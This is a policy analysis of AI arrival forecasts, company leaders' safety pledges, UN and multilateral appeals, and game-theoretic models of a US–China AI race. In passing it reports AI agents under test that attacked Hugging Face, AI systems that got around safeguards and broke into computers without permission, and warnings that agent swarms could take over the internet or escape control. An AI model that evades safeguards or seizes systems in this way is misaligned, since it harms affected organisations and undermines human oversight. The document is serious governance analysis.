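On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). They made voluntary commitments to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Amodei later cited the accord as support for embedded evaluators, so leaders who disagree about how fast to develop AI could all sign it.

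Only some of these statements tie their authors to anything that outsiders can check:

| Leader | Expectation | When others could check it | What he has promised or proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | A swarm of agents may be able to take over the internet | March to September 2027, through tests of capability | Evaluators inside Anthropic, now at work, and joint limits with government help |
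| Altman | Slowing down will be worth its cost | No date | Evaluators inside OpenAI, and openness to a slower pace |
| Hassabis | AGI will arrive imminently | Only once "imminently" has a date | A standards body by the end of 2026, with models shared 30 days before launch |
| Zuckerberg | The rest of the 2020s will probably be decisive | Around 2030 | Voluntary audits under the White House accord |

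### How far to trust them

Company leaders have information that others lack, and they don't always exaggerate in public. In August, Anthropic's public account of how much AI had sped up its research was more cautious than the private version of the same report. A company that only wanted to look powerful would have made the public version less cautious. Amodei also admitted in his essay that Anthropic had experienced incidents similar to OpenAI's, though less severe.

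Company leaders' dates have tended to be too early. Todd found that what they expected within six months took six to 18 months. If Amodei's range of six to 12 months slipped by the same factor, it would run from March 2027 to September 2029. In March 2025 he expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months, but in June 2026 he claimed only that it wrote most of the code at the major AI companies.

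The companies' commercial interests are a more serious problem. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that it comes second to his commercial ambitions. Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, and he was "not worried enough to delay going public". The company listed its shares in November, in what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever. Karpf adds that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic. For instance, the government would require rivals to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already uses. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing similarly notes that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

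Some AI company leaders have commercial reasons not to warn governments. Nvidia sells chips, so Huang would probably lose from either a slowdown or tighter export controls. Meta is behind its competitors and has reason to resist rules that would keep it there. A minister who discounts what Amodei says because of his commercial interests should also discount what Huang and Zuckerberg say.

Amodei has answered some of these charges. He acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of hype and of trying to shape regulation in its own favour. He says he keeps building AI because staying out would deprive people of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, while a company at the front can push others towards safer practices. In November he added that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, but admitted that being ahead also speeds up the whole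 field. The argument is coherent, but it would justify almost any decision to keep competing, so it can't show that a particular decision was right.

A government can ask how likely a leader would be to give the same warning if the danger were not real. Let p be the minister's initial probability that the danger is real, a the chance that the leader warns if it is, and b the chance that the leader warns if it isn't. After hearing the warning, the minister should believe in the danger with probability

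p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a danger is real, and a company leader would warn about a real danger 90% of the time. If the leader would give the same warning 60% of the time without a real danger, because it attracts investors or helps to shape regulation, then hearing the warning raises the probability of danger only to 14%. If the leader would give a false warning only 20% of the time, the probability rises to 33%. These numbers are made up, but they show how much stronger a warning is as evidence when the risk of being caught deters false ones.

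### Evaluators who could check the forecasts

Embedded evaluators could check a company's forecast if the company states it precisely enough. Evaluators and Anthropic could agree in advance on a test in a sealed network that measures, for example, how many defended computers a swarm can seize and how long it keeps them. They could run the test on unreleased models every few months and publish the results. By September 2027, governments could then compare the results with Amodei's warning, even if no swarm had attacked anything. The evaluators could also compare what a company tells the public with what its staff write internally.

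Karpf doubts that such evaluators would stay independent. Amodei compares them with the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Anthropic has advertised entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Karpf argues that evaluators who earn a fifth of what the Anthropic staff beside them earn will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic, and that paying them as much would make them depend on funders with a stake in the company. He also cites the writer SE Gyges, who says METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke.

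METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence, so its record is better than this criticism suggests. But readers had to take METR's word for much of its October assessment because of Anthropic's redactions.

Legislation could fix part of this. Amodei wants governments to require evaluators at every frontier company. That would address Karpf's complaint about voluntary arrangements if the law also stopped companies from dismissing the evaluators. Lawmakers could pay evaluators from a levy on the whole industry and make them wait before joining a company they had inspected. Other governments would still need a reason to believe an American evaluator's report about an American company, and seeing the redacted evidence in confidence would give them a stronger one.

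## How the UN and groups of states have used the forecasts

Governments and UN officials have repeated much of what scientists and company leaders say about the speed of AI progress, but have mostly left out the predicted dates. Of the main international appeals for rules on frontier AI between September 2025 and November 2026, only the first supported its deadline with a forecast for a particular year.

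### The end-of-2026 deadline

Two campaign groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* during the UN General Assembly in September 2025. Red lines are uses or behaviours of AI that states would prohibit under any circumstances. More than 300 prominent people have signed the call, including 11 former heads of state and ministers and OpenAI's chief scientist. The call asks governments to agree on red lines and have strong enforcement in place by the end of 2026.

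The call warns only that human control will become harder "in the coming years". The organisers give a more specific forecast in their answers to common questions, where they cite a 2024 safety evaluation by Google DeepMind. Experts in that evaluation estimated when AI could copy itself and spread across the internet on its own. They thought this might be possible as early as late 2025, and their median estimate was 2027. The call's deadline fell between those dates, so AI might have gained this ability before an agreement was reached, even if the deadline was met.

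This forecast supports only part of the request. Self-replication is one of the organisers' ten example red lines. Others, such as a ban on using AI to generate child abuse images, concern things AI can already do, so the case for them doesn't depend on when a new capability will arrive.

The organisers' plan was also less ambitious than the call. Under it, states would endorse some initial red lines at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and define them more clearly at the UN dialogue in Geneva in July. By the end of the year, either the General Assembly would invite negotiations or a group of willing governments would launch them. Treaty talks would therefore start around the call's deadline for working enforcement. The plan was more realistic, because the call left governments only 15 months, and even the Montreal Protocol, which the organisers cite as a precedent, took about two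 years from the start of talks to entry into force.

By early December 2026, governments had not agreed on the red lines. In New Delhi, 86 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that contained no concrete commitments to regulate AI, according to The Daily Tribune's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*. The campaign held six workshops in five countries, and the same six dangers came up at every one, including loss of control, cyberattacks and help with building weapons of mass destruction. That gives negotiators a starting point, although the participants probably already favoured red lines.

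At a Security Council debate in September 2025, Guterres renewed his call for a treaty by 2026 to ban lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*. On 24 November 2026 he was still asking states to launch the negotiations, Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports. European leaders and experts already thought such weapons existed or were very close, so uncertainty about when they will arrive is unlikely to be the main reason for the delay.

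### Scientific reports without arrival dates

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England, also commissioned a series of reports in which scientists assess the evidence. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) draws on more than 100 experts to summarise what is known about general-purpose AI. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated someone to its advisory panel.

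The AI experts had full discretion over the content, whereas governments approve the UN climate panel's summaries for policymakers line by line. The AI experts can therefore report a forecast that a government dislikes. But no government has formally accepted their findings, so negotiators can't hold one another to them.

The UN's scientific panel has 40 members, including two each from the United States and China, who serve in a personal capacity. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian AI scientist who led the Bletchley report, co-chairs it. The General Assembly asked the panel to record disagreements as well as consensus. In its preliminary report, published in July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) gave governments measurements of how fast AI capabilities have been advancing but did not predict when they would reach a given level.

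The panel reported that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has doubled every four to seven months. If this trend continues, the panel expects AI agents to "soon" do tasks that take programmers days or weeks, but it gave no date. If task length doubles every four months from METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, systems would reach month-long tasks in May 2027. If it doubles every seven months, they would reach them in May 2028. The panel didn't say how likely either pace was to continue.

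The panel was vaguer still about the more distant future. It called early agents that handle real work "short-term", networks of agents "medium-term" and self-improving agents "long-term", but gave no years for any of them. It mentioned that some forecasters expect AI's growing role in AI research to speed up progress, but gave no probabilities. Three months later, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. People still supervise that work, so it isn't full self-improvement, but the estimate might have surprised a minister who had read "long-term" as "decades away".

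The panel was much more precise about economics. It gave estimates ranging from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a tenfold rise in output if AI automates nearly everything. It also reported a survey of economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and superforecasters, whose median forecast was that AI would add about 1.2% a year to US productivity by 2030, or up to 2% if AI improves rapidly. Most of the disagreement was about how labour markets would absorb AI, even among people who assumed the same rate of technical progress.

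A finance minister can use that because it includes a central estimate, a faster case and a reason why experts disagree. The panel could present arrival dates in the same form in its first full report, due in 2027, and add the probability of early arrival, which matters most to negotiators.

The panel described an "evidence dilemma" instead of giving a date. Governments need evidence before they make major decisions about AI, but by the time they have it, acting may be too late. This is close to the argument from lead time, and it applies under many different forecasts. But it also applies equally to every decision, so it doesn't help a government decide whether to hurry over an incident hotline or a cap on training, although a mistaken cap would do far more harm.

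Because the panel is not allowed to recommend policies, others used its findings to call for action. In the press release for the United Nations (2026) report, Guterres warned that waiting was becoming more harmful and urged leaders to act without delay. Bengio added that scientists can't currently guarantee that AI won't cause catastrophic harm as it becomes more capable.

On 21 September the panel itself gave a sharper warning, describing current safeguards as "unravelling", according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026). The warning followed the summer's attack on Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was testing.

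### The Call for Control

On the same day, Finland and Norway published a joint appeal for stronger oversight, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It had 22 signatories at launch. The Finnish announcement, the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), counts 20 countries, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. Aguirre counts all 22 signatories as countries. The appeal remains open to other leaders, so later totals can differ.

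The signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. Britain, France, Japan, India, the United States and China were not on the original list.

The leaders based their case on recent events in which AI systems had got around the safeguards in tests, exploited software weaknesses and entered real computer systems without permission. They also cited warnings from scientists and executives that development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks. They wanted action "now" but did not say when they expected particular AI capabilities to arrive or set a deadline.

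They made three requests:

- Companies should adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and help every region get access to expertise.
- UN member states should explore creating an institution that can set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

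The first request sounds the firmest, but the leaders addressed it to companies and did not promise to make the testing mandatory by law. The third could lead to the strongest obligations, although states are asked only to "explore" the idea.

Forecasts still influenced this text indirectly. The Finnish announcement noted that the heads of the largest American AI companies had been warning for weeks about where their own companies were heading. Amodei's warning had included a range of 6 to 12 months for a possible takeover of the internet. The governments included his concern about speed but not this range.

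### The Security Council meeting

France convened the UN Security Council on 23 September to discuss AI. Speakers included Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face. Bengio told the Council that the dangers were "real and imminent", according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). "Imminent" conveys urgency but could mean months or several years.

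Altman warned that people "could lose control of the future to AI". He said rival countries had sometimes cooperated when a powerful new technology appeared, and argued that they must do so again now. Amodei told the Council that badly managed AI could be a risk to all of humanity. Neither statement gives a timeline for these risks.

Amodei asked for less than the slowdown he had proposed 11 days earlier. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that he asked countries to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing. Governments could start on all three whether they expect superintelligence in 2027 or 2040.

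The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, accepted the warnings, arguing that governments couldn't ignore the company leaders "because they are right". He promised to put control of AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, and wants a single set of global standards. But if Amodei's range is correct, a swarm of agents could be able to take over the internet before the G20 reaches an agreement.

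The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the moment to the beginning of the atomic age and called for international regulation now. The comparison conveys the scale of the problem, but it also suggests that agreement could come too slowly, since the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after the first nuclear explosion.

The United States opposed any new global governance structure, and China warned against dividing the world into rival technology blocs. Both are permanent members of the Security Council and can veto its resolutions, so the Council could not adopt binding rules just because Britain and France accepted the warnings.

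### Paris and Bridgetown

On 9 November the leaders of six countries signed the Paris Call with ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and several civil society groups. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the governments as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. All except France had already signed the Call for Control.

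The signatories promised to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format, and build a shared public collection of testing material. They also committed to strict compliance with safety standards set or recognised by national authorities, backed by independent evaluation. This language is firmer than the September appeal's, but each country can still decide how demanding its standards are.

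The declaration refers to the urgent need for "tangible and immediate results". However, The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the declaration sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The signatories cite earlier summits, the Security Council meeting and the Call for Control in support.

Two weeks later, at the Bridgetown summit on 23 November, Guterres did set a deadline. He called on member states to begin discussions on a framework for managing AI risks, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Xinhua reports that he wanted them to develop it within a year. The framework would include safety measures, testing and oversight, as well as support so that every country can apply it.

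Guterres mentioned recent cyberattacks, AI behaviour that developers had not always expected, and the developers' warnings. In these accounts, he did not base the one-year deadline on a particular forecast. His term ends in December 2026, so he will not be in office to enforce it. He raised the framework again at the Security Council the next day, but Xinhua's report did not mention the deadline.

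A year is probably enough to agree on a voluntary framework but very short for a binding one. Guest expected a treaty between the US and China on dangerous training runs to take two to eight years to negotiate, and Guterres is asking 193 countries to agree. Many of them have little experience with AI discussions. Guterres noted that 111 of the countries at July's Global Dialogue had never taken part in one.

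Whether a framework finished in November 2027 would come soon enough depends on the forecast. Christiano gives a one in three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist by then if nobody slows down, so even a framework finished on time could be too late. Erdil gives a 10–20% chance of an intelligence explosion within three years, or about 3–7% in the first year if the risk is spread evenly. The framework would also need time to take effect.

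The summit's host, Barbadian Prime Minister Mia Mottley, suggested a faster safeguard: governments should buy an AI company's models only if they can cut off access to them in an emergency. A country could write that condition into its next contract without waiting for other states. But it would not stop an attack by AI running elsewhere, and a small country may lack the bargaining power to insist on it.

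### Forecasts and political calendars

The table compares the reasons and deadlines in these appeals.

| Text | Evidence about timing | Deadline | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, September 2025 | AI may be able to spread on its own, median 2027 | End of 2026 | Enforceable international prohibitions |
| Preliminary report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, July 2026 | Task length doubles every four to seven months | None | None, since the panel cannot recommend policies |
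| Call for Control, published by the President of the Republic of Finland, September 2026 | Incidents and warnings about pace, no date | None | Testing, common standards and work towards an institution |
| Paris Call, published by the Prime Minister of Canada, November 2026 | Growing capabilities and autonomy, no date | None | Shared evaluation methods and compliance with national standards |
| Guterres in Bridgetown, reported by allAfrica and Xinhua, November 2026 | Incidents and developers' warnings, no date | November 2027 | A risk management framework with independent oversight |

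Both deadlines fit the political calendar better than a forecast. The Red Lines organisers launched their call at one General Assembly and planned its steps around the following year's summits. Guterres's one-year period includes the UN panel's first full report, the second session of the Global Dialogue in May 2027 and most of Britain's G20 presidency.

Forecasts do not seem to have determined the deadlines. In November 2026, several forecasters moved their dates earlier, some by more than a year, but the deadline Guterres set that month was 11 months later than the one in the Red Lines call. The comparison is imperfect because different people set the two deadlines and asked for different things, and a secretary-general has to choose a date that governments might accept.

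Following the calendar has advantages, since ministers already plan to attend these meetings and a fixed date forces officials to prepare a text. But to judge whether the text will be ready in time, governments would have to compare the date with a range of forecasts, and none of these appeals calls for that.

### Incidents compared with dates

Serving governments seem to have found incidents more persuasive than dated forecasts. The Red Lines call, which included a dated forecast, attracted former presidents and ministers. The Call for Control relied on incidents, and 22 leaders, almost all of them heads of state or government, backed it on its first day.

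Other differences could explain much of this, however. Two governments organised the second appeal and could approach other leaders directly. It also asked for less. By September 2026, the heads of the biggest AI companies were themselves asking to slow down. The Red Lines call mentioned deceptive behaviour by AI as well as forecasts.

Incidents have a practical advantage over forecasts in diplomacy. A government that expects superintelligence in 2045 can still agree that AI agents broke into other people's computers last summer. It doesn't have to accept anyone else's probabilities, and it won't look foolish if a predicted year passes without superintelligence.

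The Hugging Face attack did little damage. It alarmed governments mainly because they expected later agents to be more capable, which is a forecast. A text that gives no date for those capabilities is easier to sign, but it also leaves unstated how fast AI is assumed to advance, so governments can't easily discuss that assumption or notice when it has become outdated.

### Urgency and obligations

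Political concern about AI has grown much faster than legal obligations. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI during the General Assembly's main week in 2026, up from three in 2017. None of the appeals since September 2025 has led to a treaty on frontier AI, or even to formal negotiations on one.

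The promises became more specific during 2026, but fewer states made them. The New Delhi declaration had 86 signatories, including the United States and China, but no concrete commitments. The Paris Call contained some commitments, but only six governments signed it at first, and neither the United States nor China was among them. French President Emmanuel Macron said in a video message to the Bridgetown summit that the number had risen to 18. The Paris Call can't bind most frontier AI companies unless they sign it or governments back it with law.

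Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the appeals at the General Assembly but argued that the urgency requires practical measures. The institute wants every country to license powerful AI, make companies liable for harm and halt recursive self-improvement. It also wants countries to close their markets to companies that don't meet basic safety requirements. National laws could take effect sooner than a treaty, but a halt in a country with no frontier companies would change little by itself.

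Such countries could gain more influence by setting conditions on access to their markets. Macron argued in the same message that companies should have to agree to the principles of the Paris Call before they can sell in a market. A large group of countries could use this requirement to put real pressure on American and Chinese developers, even if the American and Chinese governments did not agree to it. It would work best on companies that want to sell their models abroad, and much less well on a project that a government keeps for its own use.

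## How the same forecast can discourage an agreement

A government that expects powerful AI within a year or two has a reason to want an agreement limiting it, because going without one looks more dangerous. But the same forecast also makes a lead over rivals look more valuable, which gives the government a reason to develop powerful AI first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed worse.

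### A game between two states

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) worked out when rivals would hold back. In their model, two countries each choose between developing AGI at a normal pace (restraint) and speeding up by spending less on safety (racing). In the version used here, each country keeps to its choice until AGI arrives.

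The country that gets AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If one races alone, the other's chance falls to x. When AGI arrives after either country has raced, both pay a shared cost c, which stands for dangers such as losing control of it. In a year without AGI, a country receives C if both hold back and F if it races alone. With h as the chance that AGI arrives in a given year, mutual restraint is stable if

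h × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < (1 − h) × (C − F)

The left side is what a country can expect to gain by racing alone if AGI arrives that year. The right side is what it can expect to lose if AGI doesn't arrive, for example because a rushed programme wastes money or provokes sanctions.

Suppose coming first is worth 100 points and coming second 20. If a country races while its rival does not, its chance of being first rises from 50% to 70%, which is worth 16 points. A country that races loses 1.5 points in every year without AGI, whatever the rival does. Each country would lose 200 points from a loss of control, so c is 8 if racing adds 4 percentage points to that risk and 20 if it adds 10. The table shows a country's average yearly gain from racing for the three medians in the earlier lead-time example, assuming the same chance of arrival every year.

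| Median forecast | Chance of arrival each year | Rival holds back, racing adds 4 points of risk | Rival holds back, racing adds 10 points of risk | Rival is already racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2040 | 5% | −1.0 | −1.6 | −0.7 |
| End of 2032 | 11% | −0.5 | −1.8 | +0.4 |
| End of 2028 | 29% | +1.3 | −2.2 | +3.6 |

If racing adds 4 points of risk, restraint is stable with a median of 2040 or 2032 but not with a median of 2028. It stops being stable when the yearly chance of arrival passes 16%, which corresponds to a median about four years away. The countries then face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced.

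If racing adds 10 points of risk, a nearer date instead makes racing alone less attractive, because the shared loss is also closer. The break-even point is 8 points of added risk, where the expected loss equals the 16 points a country gains by racing. Two governments can therefore accept the same 2028 forecast and draw opposite conclusions, because they disagree about whether anyone could control the result.

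Fear of losing control makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. If its rival is racing, a country bears the shared risk whether or not it races too, so the size of that risk doesn't affect its decision. With a median forecast of 2028, each country would hold back only if it was confident that the other would too. Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation requires ways to verify what the other side is doing.

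*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* reaches a similar result with a simpler game, in which nothing happens if neither side builds superintelligence. If disaster is k times as bad as winning is good, mutual restraint becomes stable once the chance of disaster exceeds 1/(1 + k). This threshold is 50% if disaster is as bad as winning is good, and 10% if it is nine times as bad. It doesn't depend on how much a country would suffer by coming second. The threshold is lower in the RAND example because a country that holds back there gives up only part of its chance of winning.

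### Whether danger deters a race

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, doubts that even a huge shared danger would stop countries once a race has begun. In Tan's model, the winner takes almost everything, and a disaster ruins both sides whoever causes it. The harm from a disaster therefore cancels out when a country compares deploying first with waiting. Making the disaster worse only adds to the situations in which countries deploy AI even though they expect a net loss. Tan also predicts that smaller accidents would not slow the race, because countries would still gain as much by winning.

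This conclusion depends on the rival going ahead regardless. If slowing down leads the rival to slow down too, it reduces the danger, and the harm no longer cancels out. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a game in which two companies watch each other and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the danger grows as the more advanced company gets further ahead of that research.

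When the danger is low, the companies race. When it is moderate, racing and pacing are both stable, so the outcome depends largely on what each company expects the other to do. When it is high, constant racing is no longer stable. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, but a race remains possible even when safety research almost keeps up with AI. The companies in the model care only about profit, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

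They also found that secrecy makes pacing harder. If a company can hide its progress for a fixed time, it can build a lead before its rival reacts, and the longer it can hide, the more tempting this becomes. Evaluators inside companies could shorten the delay, but only if the rival trusts their reports.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) makes a different case for restraint. Superintelligence would give one country a decisive military advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, and that is also when people would be most likely to lose control of it. Rivals might also attack a project they expected to make them powerless. On this view, a government that raises its estimate of the military advantage should also raise its estimate of the danger.

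However, it matters how much the danger grows relative to the prize. If the gap between first and second place in the RAND example doubled to 160 points, racing would have to add 16 points of risk, instead of 8, before a nearer date favoured restraint. A government could accept that the prize and the danger are linked and still race if it thought the danger was growing more slowly than the prize.

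### The gap between the United States and China

The games so far assume the rivals are equal, but the United States is ahead of China. Epoch AI has estimated that China's best models are about seven months behind. The difference in hardware is much larger. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, published in November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

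Both estimates can be right, because developers can learn from published research and make better use of the chips they have. The hardware gap could matter more if AI takes over AI research, since a country with more chips could run more automated researchers.

A seven-month gap also represents a larger difference in capability when progress is fast. At METR's doubling time of 130.8 days, the length of tasks that models can complete grows about threefold in seven months. If progress were twice as fast, it would grow almost tenfold. A forecast of rapid acceleration can therefore make the same lead look decisive to Washington and threatening to Beijing.

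*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models how a lead affects each side's willingness to pause. In the model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. A state that pauses takes every precaution and can still get superintelligence first. The table applies the paper's formulas to a winner-take-all contest with low uncertainty about what it takes to win. It shows how bad a catastrophe must be, as a multiple of the value of winning, for each side to pause when the other does.

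| Leader's chance of winning at equal pace | Leader pauses from | Follower pauses from |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no lead) | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 73% | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| 88% | Any cost | 3.6 |

A larger lead makes the leader more willing to pause, because it will probably win anyway, but makes the follower less willing. If the leader races, a follower with a 27% chance of winning pauses only if catastrophe is more than 13 times as bad as winning is good.

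However, a leading state that is willing to slow down may not be willing to bargain. If it can be careful on its own without losing its lead, it has little reason to offer its rival anything in return. If the United States expected superintelligence within seven months, it could expect to build it before China without a treaty, and negotiators could hardly finish one in that time. If superintelligence were ten years away, China might take the lead, and limits on both sides would protect the United States too.

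China has the opposite problem, because a treaty that froze both countries' models at today's level would make its temporary lag permanent, and equal limits on growth would preserve the gap. Salib expects China to refuse any deal of that kind. A forecast that powerful AI will arrive soon makes China more suspicious of such a deal, because it would have less time to catch up before the limits began to matter.

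Roussel and colleagues also found that confidence encourages racing. When the uncertainty in their formula doubles, the threshold for two equal rivals falls from 1.6 to about 0.8, because cutting corners is less likely to decide who wins. A forecaster who persuades governments that superintelligence is certainly feasible, but not that it is dangerous, could therefore make an agreement less likely.

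Two of the paper's seven authors, including Aguirre, work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. They nevertheless acknowledge that there currently seems to be limited room for a moratorium. Their model treats the contest as a single decision, but real governments can change course.

### The positions of Washington and Beijing

The US government has concluded that it should race, though mostly without citing a date. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2026 that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or build new global governance. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that the United States was leading China "by a lot" and would keep it that way. Trump has also called fears about AI a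 "hoax". EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he repeated his opposition to global rules in Shenzhen on 19 November.

These statements suggest that Trump disagrees with the companies' warnings more about danger than about timing. In the RAND example, a government that sees no shared danger would race if the median were less than about eight years away, rather than less than four. Telling such a government that AI will arrive sooner would strengthen its case for racing.

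In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gives a more immediate reason for staying ahead, calling an American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models already in use for cyberattacks. Three days before Trump met Chinese President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said China was probably many years behind in making its own advanced chips.

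China's government has spoken more favourably of cooperation. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, warned the Security Council against technology blocs and promoted open-source models. In Shenzhen, Xi called for China and the United States to coordinate against AI security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

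This position also suits a country that is behind. Technology blocs would cut China off from chips, while open models help its companies win users abroad. But no government can recall a model once a company has published it, so open release would make some limits harder to enforce. China's support for human control doesn't show that it would accept a cap on its own development.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

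The two governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade talks, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November.

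Trump and Xi announced no binding limits on AI development at their summit. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the new working groups could keep problems from escalating. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). If officials use that name for today's products, it will be harder to write separate rules for AI that exceeds the best human experts.

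Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 10 November, Bessent set out modest aims for the dialogue. They include sharing methods for testing models and setting up a direct channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, officials still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

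The leaders discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but news reports don't describe a separate round of talks between officials, so it is unclear whether the planned November round took place in that form. The main result, according to Bessent, was that Trump and Xi agreed that people must be involved in military decisions that use AI. He described the agreement both as covering "any military decisions" and as covering only major operations, a difference that could matter a great deal for drones or cyber defence.

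An incident channel and a rule that a person must approve an attack don't affect who reaches superintelligence first, so governments that expect to compete can accept both. Regular contact may also help them judge whether the other side would keep a more demanding promise. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can help bring about the future it describes. If investors believe superintelligence is near, they may pay for more data centres, and rivals may hurry to keep up. A forecast can also turn out wrong because people who believed it slowed development down.

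A simple formula combines the two effects. Suppose that moving a forecast one year earlier causes people to bring the real date forward by k years. If forecasters then update again and people react in the same way, the total change approaches

1 / (1 − k)

If k is 0.2, a revision of one year grows to 1.25 years. If restraint dominates and k is −0.2, it shrinks to about ten months. k is hard to measure because the technical results that lead forecasters to revise their dates also attract investment directly.

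The evidence that forecasts speed up development is mostly anecdotal. Abraham and colleagues mention that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin urged its AI staff to work 60-hour weeks to win the race to AGI. Roussel and colleagues recount how the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued against a ban on superintelligence by pointing to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose head had announced a path to superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment. But AI companies' revenue has also grown faster than most forecasters expected, so investors had good reasons to spend more even if they didn't believe in superintelligence.

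Roussel and colleagues offer the best evidence for the opposite effect. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter asking for a pause attracted more than 30,000 signatures. By the end of that year, the US government had required developers to share safety test results, Britain had hosted the Bletchley summit, and both countries had announced AI safety institutes. In May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to form a network of such institutes.

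These measures show that warnings can influence governments, but they don't show that AI development slowed. Trump revoked the US order in January 2025. Time horizons have doubled faster since 2023 than over METR's full record. The warnings of September 2026 are too recent to judge in the same way. Anthropic and OpenAI both called for a slower pace and then released new models by 23 September, although they had presumably trained those models before the call.

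A forecast that advanced AI is near probably speeds up development before it can lead to an agreement that slows it. A company can hire more staff or order more chips within weeks, far less time than rival states need to reach an agreement.

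## How disagreement about dates affects bargaining

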